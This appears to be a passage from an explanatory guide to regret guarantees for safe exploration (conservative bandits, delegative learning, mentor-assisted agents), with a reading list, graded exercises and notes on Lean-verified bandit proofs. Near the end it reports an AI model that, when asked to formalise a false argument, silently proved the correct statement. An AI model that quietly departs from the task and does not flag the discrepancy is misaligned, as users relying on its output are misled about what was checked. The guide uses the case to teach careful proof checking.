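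Most theorems also either assume there are no traps or stop counting the losses from a trap once the agent is inside. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) points out that, for general enough classes of environments, algorithms with low regret when these losses are not counted eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Staying close to a default

One remedy is to limit how much the agent may lose while it explores. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff et al., 2016) gives the learner a default arm with mean reward μ₀, such as a company's current web page. At every time t, the arms pulled so far must have a total mean reward of at least (1 − α)μ₀t. The paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, tracks a budget, which is the amount by which the total exceeds this minimum. If a cautious estimate shows that the budget would stay at zero or above after pulling the arm UCB would choose,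 the algorithm pulls that arm. Otherwise, it pulls the default arm.

With α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, each default pull adds 0.05 to the budget and each pull of a worthless arm uses up 0.45, so nine default pulls pay for one such experiment. With K alternative arms and a logarithmic factor L, the constraint holds at all times with high probability, and regret is at most of order

√(KTL) + KL/(αμ₀).

The second term is the extra regret due to caution, and a lower bound shows it is unavoidable up to the logarithmic factor. With adversarial rewards, this term grows to order KL²/(αμ₀)² for the method.

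The guarantee assumes that the default is acceptable and that later rewards can offset losses. It limits the running total of losses, but not individual harms. After 10,000 default pulls, the budget is 500, which is enough for 1,111 consecutive pulls of a worthless arm. In environments with states, even the constraint is hard to formulate. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), never falling below the reward the baseline policy would actually have collected is "impossible to achieve".

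### Asking for help

Kosoy's delegative learning allows environments with traps. In each round the agent either acts itself or delegates to an advisor and watches what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some ε. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing a finite MDP and the advisor's behaviour. It uses posterior sampling, but takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it has not ruled out, and otherwise delegates. In the problem of Heaven and Hell, the agent learns which way is safe by delegating once.

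For N hypotheses, normalised regret is at most of order N^(3/2) (1 − γ)^(1/4), leaving out logarithms and other parameters, and the number of delegations to the advisor grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). With ten hypotheses, lowering this bound to 0.01 takes an effective horizon of about 10¹⁴ rounds, even without the constants. A regret of 0.01 still permits a 1% chance of falling into a trap that forfeits all reward. However, the agent can become much better than its advisor. In a bandit, even an advisor that acts at random meets the assumptions.

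Plaut, Zhu and Russell drop the list of hypotheses and let the agent ask a mentor what to do. They first show that an agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long game, even if the mentor never would. Their positive result needs two more assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension (or finite VC dimension, if the inputs aren't too concentrated). The second, which they call "local generalization", is that copying the mentor's action from a situation at distance r adds at most Lr to the risk, for some constant L.

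The agent runs exponential weights on the mentor's answers, and asks the mentor whenever no earlier answer within distance ε of the current input supports the chosen action. Each mistake then adds at most Lε to the risk. For n-dimensional inputs, regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. With n = 1 and a million rounds, these rates give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions.

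Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), and the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The product of the two, T^(−1/(2n+2)), bounds the total added risk and tends to zero. A catastrophe costs at most T in reward, so regret is at most of order

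T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The number of questions has the same order. Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and 534,000 when n = 10, so in ten dimensions the agent may have to ask on more than half of the steps.

Regret here compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have received on its own path from the same starting state. If the agent ends up in hell when the mentor would have reached heaven, its regret therefore includes the full difference in reward. But the guarantee is of little use if the mentor is reckless, and unlike Kosoy's, it doesn't promise that the agent will improve on the mentor.

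### Which assumption carries the claim

These results also help defend regret theory. No algorithm can handle both Heaven-and-Hell environments unaided, so any guarantee must depend on something that removes the difficulty. Plaut and colleagues list the usual ways to do this: assume that every error is recoverable, judge the agent only from the state it has reached, give it prior knowledge of what is safe, or give it help. Readers can see from a precise theorem which of these it uses, and therefore what to investigate before relying on it.

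| Guarantee | Assumption that carries it | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | the agent can get from any state to any other | exploration ends in a trap |
| Conservative UCB | the default arm is acceptable | the constraint protects a harmful default |
| Delegative learning | the advisor never enters a trap | the agent treats a fatal action as safe |
| Mentor with local generalization | similar situations call for similar actions | the agent copies a fatal action without asking |

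A hospital could check the last assumption by testing whether a treatment that is right for one patient is safe for the patients its software rates as similar. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm requires those similarity ratings to be exact. They compare this requirement to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they describe as a major open problem.

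## Textbooks, courses and an order of study

No book teaches all the mathematics behind the infra-Bayesian regret bounds. The bandit texts cover Markov decision processes (MDPs) only briefly, the reinforcement-learning texts mostly assume that the environment resets after each episode, and none of the standard texts covers credal sets.

### The main texts

*Bandit Algorithms* (2020) by Lattimore and Szepesvári is the most complete textbook on bandits, and they offer a free PDF. Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* is shorter and easier. The free online version, last updated in April 2024, is better than the printed 2019 edition because it has corrections and new exercises.

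Two older works are still useful. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) covers the core results in 122 pages and is free as a preprint. The other is Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), for which Valko's list *Books & Tutorials* links only to the publisher's edition.

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* is free for personal use. Hazan's *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* is also free, and its second edition came out in 2022. Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun distribute *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* as a free working draft, and Foster and Rakhlin have revised their free monograph. Hutter's *Universal Artificial Intelligence* came out in 2005, and Hutter, Quarel and Catt published a more introductory successor in 2024.

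| Text | What it proves | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Szepesvári | upper and lower bounds for most kinds of bandit | calculus, linear algebra | most of reinforcement learning |
| Slivkins | simple versions of the main bandit results | an undergraduate algorithms course | reinforcement learning, online convex optimization |
| Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi | core stochastic, adversarial and linear bounds | probability, some convexity | MDPs |
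| Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi | expert advice, adversarial bandits, repeated games | probability, convexity | most stochastic bandits, MDPs |
| Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David | PAC learning, VC and Littlestone dimensions | undergraduate probability | bandits, MDPs |
| Hazan | gradient and mirror descent | multivariable calculus, linear algebra | gap-dependent bounds, MDPs |
| Agarwal and co-authors | episodic and discounted MDPs, policy gradients | probability, linear algebra | average reward without resets |
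| Foster and Rakhlin | bounds from the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) | probability | offline learning, most computational complexity |
| Hutter | Solomonoff induction, AIXI | probability, computability | later results on AIXI's failures |

Slivkins chooses teachable proofs over the strongest results, and presents the gap-dependent lower bounds and the linear UCB algorithm without proof. This suits readers who want to understand a theorem, but not those who need to verify one.

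### Kosoy's reading list

Kosoy maintains a public self-study list for the learning-theoretic agenda, and warns that some entries may not be the best sources on their topics. For bandits, Kosoy recommends *Bandit Algorithms*, "especially" parts II, III, V and VIII. According to the table of contents, part II covers stochastic bandits with finitely many arms, part III covers Exp3 and its variants, part V covers contextual and linear bandits, and part VIII covers partial monitoring and MDPs.

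The selection leaves out four parts:

- Part I introduces probability and concentration inequalities.
- Part IV proves lower bounds for finitely many arms.
- Part VI covers adversarial linear bandits, convex analysis and mirror descent.
- Part VII includes three chapters on Bayesian methods (34 to 36), among them the one on posterior sampling.

Other entries on the list fill some of these gaps. Chapters 4 to 6 of Durrett's *Probability* cover martingales, and chapter 2 of Cover and Thomas's *Elements of Information Theory* covers KL divergence. Some lower bounds are on the list too, for linear bandits in chapters 24 and 25 and for MDPs in chapter 38, but their proofs build on the simpler ones in part IV, so it makes sense to read chapters 13 to 15 first. The Bayesian gap is harder to fill from the list. Jan Leike's thesis, a bonus entry, covers posterior sampling in general environments but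 gives no regret rates. Chapter 36 is worth adding for anyone checking the proof for delegative learning.

Kosoy suggests sections 1, 2 and 5 of Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey as an alternative to *Bandit Algorithms*. These sections are a good substitute despite their short length, because section 2 includes the Lai–Robbins lower bound and section 5 uses John's ellipsoid theorem, which Kosoy's proof for robust bandits also needs.

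The list also recommends part I and chapter 21 of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and chapter 7 of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, on repeated games. For reinforcement learning it relies more on papers, including Jaksch and colleagues on UCRL2, Even-Dar and colleagues on POMDPs without resets, and Foster, Golowich and Han on the DEC. The papers are necessary because the textbooks cover so little about agents that never restart. For universal agents the list gives Hutter's 2005 book, with Leike's thesis as a bonus. The thesis is a better starting point for readers interested in optimality, since the book predates the proofs that AIXI can stop exploring too soon.

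Two sets of recorded lectures accompany the list. Kosoy gave the first to research scholars in winter 2024. It covers much of the agenda but not metacognitive agents or infra-Bayesian physicalism, and the audio is poor. The second is a course on statistical learning theory organised by Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint, with lecture notes and homework. It is probably the better place to start for people who learn by solving problems.

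Among university courses, Jamieson's University of Washington notes (April 2026) are especially useful because they begin with martingales and lower bounds, which Kosoy's selection from *Bandit Algorithms* de-emphasizes. They then cover Exp3, linear bandits and finite MDPs. Jamieson warns that the notes omit many details, may contain errors and don't replace Lattimore and Szepesvári's book.

### Level 1: parsing a statement

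Someone who only wants to understand what a theorem claims can start with parts two and three of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. It uses slightly different terms from Kosoy's papers, calling laws "crisp causal laws" and infra-POMDPs "supra-POMDPs". Sections 4.4 and 4.5 of *Bandit Algorithms* define regret, and section 9.1 of Slivkins explains the guaranteed value of a game, which is the idea behind the maximin benchmark.

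This route requires expectations, conditional probability and geometric series. The only fact about convexity it requires is that a mixture of two points in a convex set stays in the set.

As a test, suppose a law guarantees an expected reward of 0.2 per round from arm A and 0.35 from arm B, and a theorem bounds infra-regret by 40√T. How much reward does the theorem guarantee after 10,000 rounds, and after a million?

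After 10,000 rounds the regret bound of 4,000 exceeds the benchmark of 3,500, so the theorem guarantees nothing. After a million rounds it guarantees 350,000 − 40,000 = 310,000, or 0.31 per round. A reader who used 0.2 or averaged the two arms should reread the definition of the maximin value.

### Level 2: testing the assumptions

The next step is part I of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, which gives good practice with the order of quantifiers and with realizability. Chapters 11, 13 and 15 of *Bandit Algorithms* come after that, along with section 34.6 on Bayesian regret and sections 38.1 to 38.5 on MDPs. Part four of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the infra-Bayesian versions of MDPs and their known regret bounds.

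Readers need to be comfortable with limits, conditional expectation and compact sets. They should also know the statement of a minimax theorem, but they don't need to know how to prove one.

In the first test, a paper bounds Bayesian infra-regret by √T under a uniform prior on 1,000 laws, but its abstract claims regret of at most √T under every law. What follows from the theorem? Dividing by the prior weight gives a bound of 1,000√T for each law. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that bound is useless until T exceeds a million.

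The other test is to judge a paper's claim that an algorithm for K arms has hindsight regret of order √(KT log(1/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the adversary reacts to the agent's earlier moves. *An Efficient Minimax-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial m-Set Bandits* (Bacchiocchi, Cesari and Colomboni, 2026) proves that no algorithm can beat order √(KT log(K/δ)) against such an adversary when δ is small and T is large. The claimed rate is achievable only if the adversary fixes all the losses in advance, so the proof of the claim either is wrong or uses that assumption.

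### Level 3: verifying a proof

Which chapters to read depends on the theorem the reader wants to understand. For Kosoy and Pathak's bounds on robust bandits, the most useful chapters of *Bandit Algorithms* are 3 and 5 on martingales and concentration, 7 on UCB, and 19 and 20 on linear bandits. Chapter 26 covers the convex analysis. A reader with only this goal can skip Exp3, posterior sampling and MDPs. For Appel and Kosoy's bounds, sections 7 and 8 of Foster and Rakhlin are better preparation, because they prove the classical DEC bounds that the robust versions modify.

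The reader needs measure-theoretic probability, positive definite matrices and convex duality. Kosoy's list includes the first four chapters of Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* for analysis.

One good exercise is to redo the UCB1 proof with rewards between −1 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1. The interval is twice as long, so the confidence radius has to double to √(8 ln t / s), and the leading term of the regret bound becomes 32 ln(T)/Δ instead of 8 ln(T)/Δ.

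Another exercise tests the matrix argument behind the ellipsoid learner. Let V start as the 3 × 3 identity matrix. Whenever a vector w with squared length at most 3 satisfies wᵀV⁻¹w ≥ 1, add wwᵀ to V. How many times can V be updated?

Each addition multiplies the determinant by 1 + wᵀV⁻¹w, so the determinant at least doubles with each addition. After n additions the trace is at most 3 + 3n, and by the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means the determinant is at most (1 + n)³. Therefore 2ⁿ ≤ (1 + n)³, which fails at n = 11, so at most ten additions are possible, however long the game lasts. The exercises at the end of chapters 5, 7, 15 and 20 of *Bandit Algorithms* provide further practice.

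### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Bandit algorithms in Lean* (Degenne and Rauber) formalises regret bounds for UCB and for explore-then-commit, a simpler policy that tests every arm and then sticks with the one that performed best. *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL* (Faber, 2025) verifies a UCB bound in Isabelle, another proof assistant.

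These projects can help someone working at Level 3 because they spell out steps that textbooks skip. The usual UCB proof states in one sentence that each arm's rewards can be treated as a list drawn before the game. Degenne and Rauber's *LeanBandits* justifies this in separate sections on the list model and on the distribution of an arm's nth reward. *AI4SLT* (2026), a Lean formalisation of statistical learning theory, also uncovered implicit assumptions and missing details in standard textbooks.

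But the reader still has to understand the statement. Lean Machine Learning's *Defining an Algorithm* gives this bound on the expected regret of UCB after n rounds, summed over all arms:

8cσ² log(n + 1)/gap + gap × (2 + 2 × constSum(c, n)).

Here σ² bounds the noise and c sets the size of the exploration bonus. For rewards between 0 and 1, σ² = 1/4 and c = 4 give the familiar leading term 8 log(n + 1)/gap.

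The sum includes the best arm, whose gap is zero. In ordinary mathematics that term would be undefined, but Lean defines division by zero as zero, so the term vanishes. Hillel Wayne notes that many theorem provers use this convention and that it is consistent. Lean's library similarly defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2023). An arm with no well-defined mean would therefore have "mean" 0, but the theorem's assumption about noise excludes such arms.

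The theorem allows any c > 0, but constSum can make the bound useless. The tutorial doesn't define constSum. If it is the sum of the failure probabilities, as in the usual proof, its terms are about t^(1−c), and it stays bounded only when c is above 2. At c = 1 it would be about n, and the bound would still be true but would exceed the largest possible regret.

Finally, the theorem assumes a stationary environment, in which rewards depend only on the current arm, so it doesn't cover an adversary that reacts to the agent. The library's general definition of an environment does allow such an adversary, since the feedback distribution can depend on the whole history and the current action. That is enough to state the earlier infra-regret bound for UCB1. Stating it in Lean would be a good exercise, and proving it would be a useful contribution. Lean Machine Learning's *Roadmap* lists bandits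 and online learning for the project's first year and MDPs for its second, but doesn't mention credal sets or robust bandits. The project is active, with its latest release on Reservoir (2026) dated 1 December.

### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

Even if the formal theorem matches the written one, the written proof can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to turn a false argument into Lean. The argument was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, but it factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is false, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a student who relied on the original argument would learn a false factorisation.

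Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean result needs m + 5. They don't claim the paper's lemma is false, and the mismatch doesn't affect the theorem that Lean checked, but it matters to anyone who wants to reuse the lemma. The same problem could easily arise with regret bounds, where people often borrow a concentration lemma from one paper to prove a theorem in another.

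A formalisation may also cover only part of a paper. The appendix to *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) lists what its 4,500 lines of Lean check, where the formal statements differ from the text, and which later extension they don't cover. Other authors should do the same. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Cross-Learning Contextual Bandits with Graphical Feedback* (2025) comes with more than 100,000 lines, which hardly anyone will read in full, but a reader who trusts Lean needs to inspect only the main theorem, the definitions it uses and any added axioms. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, has a registry called Palomar that publishes the exact statement of each verified result with review comments.

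AI models can help with the comparison too. When Bastounis and colleagues pointed GPT-6 Astra to the suspicious lemma and asked for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes, though being told where to look made the test easier. Bacchiocchi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra write the Lean version of their bandit proofs, used separate instances to compare that version with the paper, and then reviewed the reports themselves. Separate instances of one model may miss the same errors, so a reader who plans to rely on the theorem should still check the type of adversary, the benchmark and the order of the quantifiers by hand.
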